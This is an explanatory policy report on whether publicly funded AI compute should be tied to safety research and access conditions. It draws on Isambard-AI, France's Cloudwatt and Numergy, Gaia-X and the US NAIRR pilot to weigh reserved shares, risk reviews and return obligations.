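# Should publicly funded AI compute be tied to safety research and access conditions?

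## What public AI compute is and what could be asked in return

Public AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that a government owns, rents or subsidises and gives to chosen users free or below the market price. Most users are university researchers, though some countries also admit start-ups and public agencies. Governments have paid for scientific supercomputers for decades, mainly to run simulations, such as those of the climate and nuclear weapons. Around 2020 the most capable AI models began to need more computing power than almost any university could buy, and governments, including Britain's and India's, started programmes to narrow the gap.

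Some people want this money to come with conditions that promote AI safety. A government might reserve part of a new machine for researchers who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, or require a company that trains a model on subsidised chips to submit it for testing. Opponents reply that such conditions would burden academics and would not affect the largest AI companies.

### Why AI takes so many chips

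A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts them little by little as it processes huge amounts of text or other data. Each adjustment takes a vast number of simple multiplications, most of which can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games, suit this work because they do many calculations in parallel. Parameter counts have grown very fast. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

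AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Public programmes usually measure capacity in GPU-hours (one chip used for one hour) and distribute it in allocations, which are grants of computing time to a named project for a set period.

Training uses thousands of chips working as one machine. The chips constantly exchange results, so a training cluster needs a very fast internal network. It also needs storage that can supply data and save the partly trained model at intervals. Running the finished model, called inference, may take only a few chips per answer, but requests arrive all day and users expect quick replies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in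 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. Most of the computing is inference, since testers give the model tasks and grade the results. For a long time the computing bill hardly mattered, but now it does. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, collects the figures. HELM, a broad set of question-and-answer tests from Stanford University, took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours per openly available model in 2022. Later researchers found they could cut that a hundredfold and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Savings are much smaller for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, at two- to three-and-a-half-fold at best. One academic project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine agent tests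 once each.

Running each test once is also not enough. On one well-known agent test, the success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running every test eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The most demanding tests include training. To score one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, researchers must train it 80 times, which takes 960 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for training it once.

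These costs fall hardest on independent evaluation, where neither the model's developer nor the compute supplier decides what to test, how to test it or what to publish. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that newer tests, with long inputs and agents, were becoming prohibitively expensive for academic groups, and that well-funded private testing firms had emerged in their place. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that by July 2026 some professional safety testers were also complaining of too little time, with days instead of weeks to test a model before its release.

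Free GPU-hours cover only part of the cost of testing AI models. PaperBench, a test in which an agent tries to reproduce twenty research papers, costs about $9,500 per run. At the EvalEval article's prices, the 240 GPU-hours it uses account for about $360 of that, and nearly all the rest is fees for access to the models. If a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, outsiders can test the model only through the developer's paid service, on machines the developer controls or rents. A public supercomputer therefore helps most with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

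### How a state provides capacity

The most direct way for a government to provide AI compute is to buy a supercomputer. Britain did this with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) describe from the builders' side in *Isambard-AI*. The government asked the university for the largest system that could run on the 5 megawatts available at the site, and the suppliers fitted in 5,448 Nvidia chips. The hardware and building cost over £200 million, and five to six years of electricity and staff bring the total to more than £300 million. Ownership gives the state the most control over who gets access, but the state is also left with the hardware if it chooses the wrong chips. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, give the example of ARCHER2, an earlier British machine with no GPUs, which some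 now regard as the wrong choice.

A government can instead hand out cloud credits, a prepaid balance with a company that rents computing over the internet. In the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate credits and other services alongside the government's own machines. Davies and Vipra put the federal contribution at $30 million and the private contribution at $80 million. Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculated in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that the whole pilot amounted to roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which they thought too few for the country's researchers.

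With vouchers, the government approves a list of private providers and pays part of the bill at whichever one the user picks, which is roughly how India's programme works. The state doesn't have to guess which hardware people will want, but it gives up a good deal of control, and the money may go to companies that already dominate the market. In the cloud, these are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as the hyperscalers. Critics call it capture when a public programme drifts towards the interests of the companies it depends on or was meant to counterbalance.

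The last way is co-investment, in which public money covers part of the cost of a data centre that a private consortium builds. The European Union plans to fund four to five "gigafactories" this way, each with about 100,000 AI processors.

That is far more than most users could fill. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that researchers and start-ups mostly need small groups of GPUs for development work, plus help using them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

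### How big a public machine is

In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the largest power supply in the world was Summit, a government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that needed 13 megawatts. By March 2025, the leader was xAI's privately owned Colossus, at an estimated 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use 100,000 GPUs as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. They estimate that such a cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, some 25 to 35 times as much as Isambard-AI. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November,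 around 200 times as much as Isambard-AI, though a site of that size can run many jobs at once and need not be training a single model.

GPU-hours are a more precise measure of compute than power. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year, it would deliver about 48 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips would deliver the same amount in twenty days. At the EvalEval article's price of $2.50 an hour, the year's output is worth roughly $120 million, while Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for training one 2026 frontier model. So a machine of this size can't train a frontier model, even if a single project uses all of it.

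It can do plenty of other things. Running the full HELM tests on a large open model takes less than a ten-thousandth of the machine's year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular language or job, costs single-digit millions of dollars per model. A $5 million project would take perhaps 4 percent of the year. The machine can also train mid-sized models from scratch, and it will be able to train more capable ones as methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski also estimate that matching a 2023 model in 2026 costs under $10 million, while the original training cost several times that.

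The machine also lets researchers study what happens inside a large model, which requires the model's weights and enough chips to hold them. Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, about thirty times the memory of one Isambard-AI chip, so the academic with four GPUs can't load them. Studying models this way contributes to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

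### Four kinds of tie

Suppose a science ministry has bought a supercomputer the size of Isambard-AI and wants the purchase to benefit AI safety. It could tie the compute to safety in four ways, illustrated here with invented examples.

- A reserved share is capacity set aside in advance for one purpose or one body. The ministry keeps a tenth of the machine, nearly 5 million GPU-hours a year, for a national institute that evaluates AI models.
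- A risk review is a safety check on a project before it receives computing time, often stricter for larger requests. Anyone asking for more than half a million GPU-hours has to explain whether the resulting model could help somebody design a pathogen, and two outside biologists read the answer.
- A return obligation is something the recipient gives in exchange, such as open results, equity, spending on safety or access to its model. A start-up that trains a language model on the machine lets the institute test it for a month before release.
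- Supplier terms bind the companies that sell or donate capacity to the programme. A cloud company that rents the ministry extra chips agrees not to look at what the evaluators run on them, and to keep serving them when the model under test is its own.

Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions on users were open publication and particular licences, while profit-sharing and equity were rare because most programmes fund basic research that produces little to sell.

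### The case for and against

The simplest argument for conditions is that taxpayers should get something the public can use. Nagar and Eaves argue for public compute in terms of public goods, such as scientific knowledge, which everyone can use and nobody can easily charge for. A subsidy that ends up in one company's product fits that reasoning poorly. Davies and Vipra call this outcome value capture and suggest that programmes explore requiring recipients to publish findings, share trained models and carry out safety testing.

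Advocates also argue that the market pays for too little safety work. A safer model spares everyone some harm, but its developer can't charge everyone for that benefit, and every chip it moves to safety is one it can't use to research stronger models or serve paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels for a single week, that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety. Six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that commits them to monitor their models but sets no amount of computing for safety research.

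Still, 6 percent of Anthropic's $4.1 billion for 2025 would be about $250 million, several times the yearly cost of Isambard-AI. A reserved share of a public machine won't make up a shortfall in quantity, if there is one. The better reason to have it is independence, since researchers can use it to run tests that no developer chose and get results that no developer can hold back.

The third argument is that a ministry that hands out computing time already writes the rules for getting it, so it can usually add a condition without a new law. The weakness is that such a condition applies only to applicants.

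One objection to such conditions is that they could limit academic freedom. Allen and Taufer worry that when promotion depends on grants, researchers study what is fundable rather than what they think matters most. This concern is plausible, but it is about large national priorities in general rather than safety conditions, and they ask for surveys to test it. The evidence on paperwork is firmer. Applying for and administering grants takes time that universities with small support offices don't have, and researchers at the most research-intensive US universities already use about three-quarters of the time on the national academic machines. Each new form probably increases their share. A programme can limit this effect by exempting small requests from the extra paperwork, much as the US academic allocation system already gives quick approvals to first projects.

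Vague definitions are a harder problem. Much safety research also makes models more capable, and an official reading an application may not be able to tell whether a given project will. Gan simulates a regulator that fixes how a single developer divides its computing before knowing how safety research works. If safety work yields only safety, the fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what it would be with full knowledge. If safety work also speeds up capability research, the difference reaches 5.9 points in the main scenario. The hazard rates behind these numbers are assumptions, but the comparison suggests that classifying the work correctly matters a great deal. One way to avoid the problem is to reserve computing time for a named body, such as a government evaluator, instead of for a topic.

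The objection that recipients can go elsewhere seems the most serious for return obligations. Nagar and Eaves point out that American start-ups may be able to turn to private finance, and frontier developers don't need a 5-megawatt machine. Academics with four GPUs can't go elsewhere, but their projects are seldom the dangerous ones. Co-investment in very large sites might change that, because the state would then be offering something a big developer could use. The objection doesn't apply to a reserved share, which takes nothing from other users except some of their hours.

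How much weight these arguments deserve depends on what programmes have actually done. For each programme, we need to know who controls the capacity, whether a supplier or a later government could withdraw it, and who used it, as opposed to who was eligible. We also need to know what terms applied, whether anyone enforced them, and what evaluation or alignment research resulted.

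## Europe's sovereign clouds: Cloudwatt, Numergy and Gaia-X

European governments worried about depending on American computing well before AI chips became a concern. In the 2010s they worried about the cloud, especially the sensitive data that ministries, hospitals and banks would keep there. US law can oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. The proposed remedy became known as a sovereign cloud, one that a European state or company controls and whose data foreign governments can't access.

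France put public money into two sovereign clouds, Cloudwatt and Numergy, in 2012. Gaia-X, which the French and German governments promoted from 2019, began as a plan for a European cloud and became a set of rules. None of the three had AI safety as an aim or produced evaluation or alignment research. They still help in judging conditions on compute, because they show what happens to a public programme and its rules when it attracts few customers.

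### Two national clouds in France

The French project, Andromède, started as a single cloud. According to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*, an English summary of an article in the business daily Les Echos, the state wanted to invest €150 million in a shared server service that would cut costs for ministries and companies. The technology groups it called on couldn't agree, so they divided the money. Orange, the former telephone monopoly, and the defence company Thales launched Cloudwatt, and SFR, a competing telecoms operator, and the computer maker Bull launched Numergy.

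Cloudwatt and Numergy were each to get €75 million from the state, and Orange and Thales put another €150 million into Cloudwatt. These amounts fit the shareholdings given in the French government's *L'Etat annonce l'acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt* (2015), which were 44.4 percent for Orange, 33.3 percent for the state and 22.2 percent for Thales. The Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, held the state's shares in Cloudwatt and 33 percent of its direct rival, Numergy, so the state was a major shareholder in both.

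Loukil (2012) reported in the trade weekly L'Usine Nouvelle that Cloudwatt was aiming for €500 million in revenue by 2017. Cloud Temple's *Sovereign cloud should it be a matter of state*, an article from another French cloud provider, puts the joint target for Cloudwatt and Numergy at nearly €1 billion. In 2014 Cloudwatt's revenue was about €2 million and Numergy's was about €6 million, which together came to less than 1 percent of the joint target with three years to go.

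The finance ministry stopped paying a few months later, saying it had spent only half of the promised sums, which would be about €75 million. In March 2015 Orange announced that it was buying out both Thales and the state (Orange, 2015). The government presented the sale as the start of a second phase for Cloudwatt and promised to keep investing in Numergy. Seven months later Numergy entered reorganisation proceedings, according to *Four law firms line up on Numericable-SFR's acquisition*, a note from Franklin, one of the firms involved. That December SFR, which had by then merged with the cable company Numericable, bought the Caisse's 33 percent. It also bought the 20 percent that Atos had acquired along with Bull, according to *Numericable-SFR completed the acquisition of stakes in Numergy* (2015) by Bryan, Garnier & Co, the investment bank that handled the deal. Neither Orange nor the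 government gave a price when they announced the Cloudwatt sale, so it is hard to tell how much of the €75 million taxpayers lost.

Both names remained in use for a while as brands of the telecoms companies. *Cloudwatt to Close Service in February 2020* (Maleval, 2019) reported that Cloudwatt's customers were then offered a move to another Orange service, developed with the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied the software and the servers. Orange still ran that service from France, but a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology had ended by directing its customers to Huawei's.

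Part of the problem was that Cloudwatt mainly rented out virtual servers, which customers had to set up themselves. Analysts told the trade magazine CIO early in 2015 that this was no longer enough, and that the services a provider offered on top mattered more (*Orange looks to take over struggling French cloud*). Amazon already sold many such services. Splitting the money between two companies can't have helped either, since each had to build the same basic layer.

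The other part was a lack of demand. Neither company had an anchor customer, a big buyer whose steady orders sustain a new service in its first years. The obvious candidate was the state, which had justified the project partly by its ministries' needs, but it was far more a shareholder in the two clouds than a user. The finance and interior ministries built their own clouds, Nubo and Pi, and opened them to other departments. France's national auditors told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that these had cost about €55 million.

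The Caisse des Dépôts now takes a different approach. At a hearing in March 2026, its deputy chief executive, Catherine Mayenobe, argued that if the group finances companies such as the French AI developer Mistral, it should also try to buy their products (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 8*, 2026). The group had just run a tender for AI tools, computing capacity and technical help, worth €70 million to €140 million over its life. About 70 percent of the products on the resulting list met the tender's sovereignty criteria. The group's new cloud company, Numspot, also avoids Cloudwatt's narrow offer by concentrating on the platform layer above the servers, and it can run on several providers' machines.

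That is one institution's account of its own purchasing, and a product can be listed without anyone having used it. Mayenobe also acknowledged that the Caisse still depends on non-European suppliers for 74 percent of its infrastructure. Public buyers make up only about a fifth of the market, and she said that no IT director loses a job for choosing Microsoft.

### From a European cloud to a rulebook

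Gaia-X started from a better idea than Cloudwatt or Numergy did. Its sponsors, the German and French economy ministers Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire, wanted to pool the providers Europe already had. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, describes the plan as a joint catalogue. A customer could buy storage from OVHcloud in France and computing from Ionos in Germany, add a payment service from a third provider, and use them all as if one company had supplied them. Frank Karlitschek, who founded the German software company Nextcloud and talked to the economy ministry before the project had a name, calls this a virtual hyperscaler.

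The ministers presented the project in 2019, and in 2020 an association with 22 founding members, half of them German and half French, took it over. Another 212 organisations joined the following year. Companies from any country could join, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google did, but only companies headquartered in Europe could hold board seats. Francesco Bonfiglio, who ran the association until 2023, told the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of large technology companies, that competition rules had required open membership.

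By Bonfiglio's account, some members hoped for a European hyperscaler, some for a lobby that would get American providers restricted, and others for a standards body with compulsory rules. They could agree, however, on a description of a trustworthy service. The association wrote specifications for sharing data between companies and set up demonstration projects in various industries. These tied in with the "data spaces" of the EU's 2020 data strategy, in which companies in one sector pool information under common rules. Bonfiglio says the upper half of the X in the name stands for data and the lower half for cloud infrastructure, and that the association neglected infrastructure although it was more urgent.

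Gaia-X applies its rules through labels. A provider describes its service in a standard, digitally signed form and supports the description with declarations or certificates. An automated service called a digital clearing house then checks the description against the Gaia-X criteria and issues a credential that customers' software can read. The first two clearing houses, run by the Italian provider Aruba and Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems, opened in 2023.

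Gaia-X has three label levels above a basic tier. Level 1 covers data protection, transparency, security and the customer's ability to switch providers. Level 2 requires stronger security and gives customers the option of keeping their data in Europe. At Level 3, which is meant to put the service beyond the reach of foreign law, the data must stay in Europe, the provider must have its headquarters there, and no shareholder from outside Europe may control it. Microsoft and Amazon can therefore qualify for the first two levels with their own services, but not for the third.

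Level 3 depends on location and ownership, so a French company could in principle meet it while running American software. Orange and Capgemini already have a joint venture, Bleu, that builds on American technology. Arnaud Martin, who heads operational risk at the Caisse des Dépôts, told the March hearing that if a foreign company withdraws a service it runs itself, customers lose it at once. If a local operator runs foreign software on its own machines, it can carry on for a while, until the lack of security updates makes the system unusable. Only an operator that controls the software and can develop it avoids the problem. The same distinction applies to AI compute, where a government may own the machine and still need the supplier's software and updates.

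### Did the hyperscalers capture it?

Karlitschek told Data Center Dynamics that the hyperscalers had actively pushed Gaia-X towards its current form, which he described as specifications and "not-so-useful paperwork". He said a mid-sized company can't keep up with all of it, whereas a very large one has departments for such things. He had stopped going to meetings. Karlitschek was there from the start, but he also sells an alternative to Microsoft's office software, and he doesn't point to a particular requirement that an American member got removed.

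Bonfiglio disputes this. He told the same publication that the association's statutes were strong enough to stop anyone hijacking it, and blamed forces on the board "driven by European companies" that pulled in different directions. In the AI Now interview, he said that admitting the Americans was right and that the mistake was to let "external and internal lobbies" remove or dilute requirements. He didn't name them, though elsewhere in the interview he describes Europe as hostage to a cartel of American lobbies. Bonfiglio has interests here too, since he was defending his own record and has since founded a company, Dynamo, to build the federated cloud that Gaia-X didn't.

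Gaia-X has long answered such complaints by insisting that it never set out to build a cloud. That is true in the narrow sense that its founders decided early against creating one big company on the model of Airbus, the European aircraft maker, a decision Karlitschek welcomed. But Bonfiglio describes the strategy at the time of his selection as a "trusted, federated and hyper-distributed cloud infrastructure", which was never delivered. His successor, Ulrich Ahle, also told Data Center Dynamics that the mission still covers both data and infrastructure. Gaia-X therefore seems to have intended to create a usable cloud from data centres that others owned.

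The capture claim could hold even without any American on the board, because some of the large European members earn money as partners of the hyperscalers. Orange, a founding member, is behind Bleu, for example. Such a company gains little from rules that would shut its partner out, and it can vote. This is an inference from the companies' interests, and nobody has published minutes or votes that would settle it, but it is compatible with what both Karlitschek and Bonfiglio say.

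The French clouds are the best reason to doubt that capture explains most of Gaia-X's failure. No American company held shares in Cloudwatt or Numergy, yet both ended up with almost no customers. Their founders had fallen out before the first server was running. The four ordinary explanations for Gaia-X's trouble are a late start, the lack of an anchor customer, specifications too abstract to sell, and members with opposed interests. All but perhaps the abstract specifications also apply to the French clouds.

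The lack of a buyer probably did the most damage. European governments praised digital sovereignty but kept buying American services. Germany reportedly committed $3 billion to Oracle's cloud in its 2024 budget. The European Commission supported Gaia-X, but according to Bonfiglio it couldn't make an association's specifications mandatory, and it never gave its own definition of sovereignty. Customers didn't come on their own either. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, credited Gaia-X with turning slides into working clearing houses but said no client had ever asked him what they were for.

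Max Claps, of the market researcher IDC, takes a more favourable view of Gaia-X's effects. He thinks it hastened the hyperscalers' own "sovereign" offers, which let customers choose the territory where their data sits, and that these now satisfy 95 percent of use cases, even in regulated industries. If he is right, voluntary rules can still influence a market, because the big suppliers learn from them what worries their customers. But the suppliers decide which rules to adopt, and they chose data location, which costs them little, while keeping the ownership that Level 3 rules out.

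### What happened to the market

Most of the fall in European cloud providers' share of their home market came before Gaia-X had anything to offer. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst firm whose figures both sides of the debate tend to use, put that share at 27 percent at the beginning of 2017 and well under 16 percent in the second quarter of 2021, when the Gaia-X association was just recruiting its members (Digitalisation World, *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*). A year later it was 13 percent (Synergy Research Group, *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share*, 2022).

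Synergy Research Group later revised the series. *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) shows the share falling from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then staying at about that level. Bonfiglio gives a much steeper drop, from 26 percent to 10 percent between 2017 and 2020, and names no source.

European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 percent of it, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each. Gaia-X probably doesn't explain why the European share levelled off after 2022, because its clearing houses didn't open until 2023 and Maisto's clients weren't asking about them.

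Synergy also estimates that US cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter. At that rate, they invest €150 million, the amount France set aside for its two national clouds, in less than a day and a half. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2012 market was much smaller, but it helps explain why a modest subsidy for a general-purpose rival had little success. It also suggests that public money achieves more in a narrower market, such as computing time for academics who can't afford to buy any.

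### Gaia-X in 2026

The Gaia-X association is still active and has its office in Brussels. APA-OTS's *Save the Date* (2026), a press release from its Austrian partners, announced its annual summit for 19 and 20 November in Vienna. Gaia-X billed the event as "Season 2.0", with an emphasis on trusted AI and market adoption, which suggests that adoption is still a concern in the project's eighth year. The association now publicly describes its work as verifiable trust and automated compliance, as in Daily Squib's *Europe has defined digital sovereignty. Now it must execute it* (2026).

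Gaia-X's best chance of becoming compulsory is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission has proposed. The Gaia-X association welcomed the proposal in June as a step towards more European capacity (Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026)). It is unclear how strict the final law will be. In November, *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found that the EU's plans for sovereign clouds leave room for American companies.

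Earlier attempts to write sovereignty into European rules have had weak results. France asked for the EU's security certificate for cloud services to include sovereignty, but the national auditors told parliament that the certificate will leave it out. The Commission's digital services department scores cloud services for sovereignty, but the French government told the Assemblée nationale in a written answer that this scheme applies only to the department's own work and sets no policy for what member states buy.

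These cases suggest that public funders should have a contract or subsidy to attach safety terms to before they decide how strict the terms should be. Gaia-X wrote terms but had no contract to put them in. Providers that ignored its labels lost no sale or subsidy, so Level 3 could change little, however strict it was. The Caisse des Dépôts wrote much looser criteria, but suppliers had a reason to meet them because they were part of a tender backed by at least €70 million.

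European law limits even that approach. Mayenobe told the deputies that a public buyer can't include very restrictive sovereignty clauses in a tender, and Bonfiglio complains that competition law requires whatever taxpayers fund to be open to everyone. Neither rule clearly prevents a safety condition that applies equally to European and American applicants, such as a requirement to submit a model for testing. A condition that favours European companies would be harder to impose.

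Conditions also do little if few people want the service. If France had attached a strict research or safety duty to Cloudwatt in 2012, the duty would have applied to a company with €2 million in revenue and would probably have driven away some of its few customers. A ministry is in a much stronger position to set conditions when researchers already queue for its machine.

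## The US National AI Research Resource

The United States has the demand that Europe's sovereign clouds lacked. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free use of supercomputers, cloud services, datasets and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has run it as a pilot since January 2024. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), a set of slides by the head of that office, reports that by April 2025 researchers had sent in more than 600 requests and NSF had approved 350 projects. The pilot's first call for projects gave priority to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". NAIRR is therefore a useful test of how much a stated priority achieves when few binding terms support it.

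### A $2.6 billion plan

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up a task force, in consultation with the White House science office, on whether and how to build a shared resource for AI research. Its twelve experts, drawn equally from universities, government and private organisations, began work in June 2021. Eighteen months later they published their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (NAIRR Task Force, 2023), which put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

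Most of that, $2.25 billion, was for computing, data and other resources. The Task Force wanted to buy them in rounds of $750 million every two years, so that part of the equipment would always be new. An independent operator would run the service for $55 million to $65 million a year, under a steering committee of federal agencies. Another $5 million a year would pay for outside reviews of how well the service worked.

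The Task Force presented the resource as a way to make safety research easier. It listed AI auditing, testing and evaluation, and AI safety among the fields that would gain from wider access, and one of its four goals was to "advance trustworthy AI". Its executive summary does not propose reserving a share of the resource for any of these fields. The summary calls for a review of planned research, using criteria written by the operator and an ethics board, but the grounds are privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, not misuse of a finished model.

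Heim and Anderljung (2022), researchers at the Oxford non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed a risk review that becomes stricter as applicants request more computing. They argued in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* that more computing generally produces a more capable model, which has more uses, including harmful ones. Reviewers can rarely foresee those uses, but they know how many GPU-hours each applicant has requested.

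A review based on size alone could miss some dangerous models because they are small. Heim and Anderljung note that someone could repurpose a drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances. Such a tool may need far less computing than a general language model. They suggest stricter rules for high-risk fields such as health care alongside the size test.

They also wanted NAIRR to provide access to closed models, because they expected developers to keep their best models behind an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Academics would then need API access as much as chips. API access would also be cheap. Training PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million, while a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of computing.

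Heim and Anderljung proposed a NAIRR platform where researchers could use their computing budgets to query, fine-tune and look inside companies' AI models, while the operator watched for misuse. They thought persuading companies to join would be the hardest part. They suggested that NAIRR could pay companies to take part and, as a return obligation, expect anyone who trained a model on its computing to make that model available on the platform.

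### How the pilot hands out computing

Congress didn't provide the $2.6 billion. The pilot exists because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave NSF 90 days to start one. NSF paid for it from existing agency budgets, supplemented by gifts from industry, according to *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* (McKenzie, 2024), a report on a House hearing. Federal agencies contribute time on their machines, and companies and non-profits contribute cloud computing, models, software and training.

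Applications to the first call could be at most three pages, according to the NAIRR Pilot instructions, and had to cover the goal, timetable, GPU-hours needed, preferred machine and place of publication. Reviewers judged whether the project fitted the call's theme, was ready to start, used a feasible method and needed this computing, as well as how experienced the team was and how much it asked for. None of the criteria concerned the harm the results could do. The closest thing to a security check was a requirement that teams flag export-controlled code and list the citizenship of members who needed accounts, because some of the machines are in federal facilities.

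In return for computing time, the pilot requires results to be open and publishable, which is the usual condition. A team that expects a commercial product has to make its own arrangement with the computing provider. NSF also posts each project's title, abstract and lead researcher online, and asks for two short progress updates and a three-page final report.

Later calls let projects run for twelve months instead of six and moved to monthly decisions. Universities, non-profits and government agencies can apply, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The pilot gives no money for the research itself, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to have their own funding, so the free computing goes to people who have already won grants or other support elsewhere.

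The pilot adopted part of what GovAI proposed on closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the donors, and Antypas lists "model access" among the things projects receive. But each developer decides what access to give researchers, and the call instructions don't require anyone who trains a model on NAIRR computing to share it through a common platform.

The pilot didn't adopt the tiered risk review. The guidance for applicants sets no upper limit on requests and asks only that applicants justify the amount scientifically. Summit, the largest machine available when the pilot launched, even had a minimum, accepting only projects that needed at least a fifth of the system.

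### From first priority to one goal of four

For a few months, safety really did come first. The call that ran until 1 March 2024 listed five research aims:

- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making them more interpretable and better at protecting privacy
- making them harder to attack
- assuring that they follow societal values and obey safety guarantees

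Fit with this theme was the first criterion listed, and other subjects had lower priority. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that 27 projects received access to NSF-funded machines and eight to Department of Energy machines. According to CDO Magazine, the projects included studies of the safety and security of language models.

The next call opened on 6 May 2024. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, on the website of a government computing centre near Chicago, reproduces its terms. "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" had become one of five subject areas, alongside cancer treatment, farming and infrastructure, manufacturing, and the environment. The call also listed eight general aims, such as building open-source models and using AI for scientific discovery. The change came under Biden, while his executive order was still in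 force. It was consistent with NSF's description of the safety focus as an initial one, but it meant that the priority had lasted little more than three months.

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the executive order, but the pilot continued. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation for NAIRR. The May 2024 call was due to stay open until the pilot ended, so safety probably remained one of its listed subjects.

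NSF's 2025 notice seeking an operator for the permanent resource, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, lists four aims. Three concern discovery, workforce and capacity, and the fourth is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". This wording drops the word "safe", but it is more specific than the Task Force's "trustworthy AI" and more favorable to alignment research than one might expect after the change of government. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, is a large part of alignment research. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, fit less obviously unless they count as security.

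The administration may have affected safety research more through grants than through NAIRR's wording. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that from April 2025 NSF cancelled grants that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had judged too focused on diversity. The topics included deepfake detection. Researchers who lose a grant may also be unable to use free computing, though it isn't known how many NAIRR projects this affected.

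### Who used it and how much there was

NSF's figures for the pilot have grown steadily, but they don't always measure the same thing. By mid-2025 the pilot had reached more than 400 research teams and educators. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, from spring 2026, lists more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all fifty states. In September 2026 NSF reported over 800 research projects, and *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put the number of teams and educators at about 900.

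The number of states doesn't show whether smaller universities gained access. Allen and Taufer's figures on the dominance of research-intensive universities cover 2014 to 2023, before the pilot. A comparable share for NAIRR would be the best test of whether it widened access.

Antypas reported in April 2025 that 80 percent of the donated resources were in use. 266 projects had received government resources and 172 had received industry ones, with some getting both. The slides also show allocations by scientific field, but these wouldn't isolate safety work, since studies of hidden attacks and of faster training would presumably both fall under computer science.

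Neither NSF's anniversary article nor its September 2026 announcement gives the number of projects on safety, security or evaluation, and no count has turned up elsewhere. This fits what NSF set out to measure. When a congressman asked at the 2024 hearing how to judge the pilot, NSF's Tess deBlanc-Knowles named the number of underserved researchers it reached and the variety of projects they completed. The abstracts are public, so a count wouldn't be hard to make. Without one, it is impossible to say whether the early safety priority changed what people worked on.

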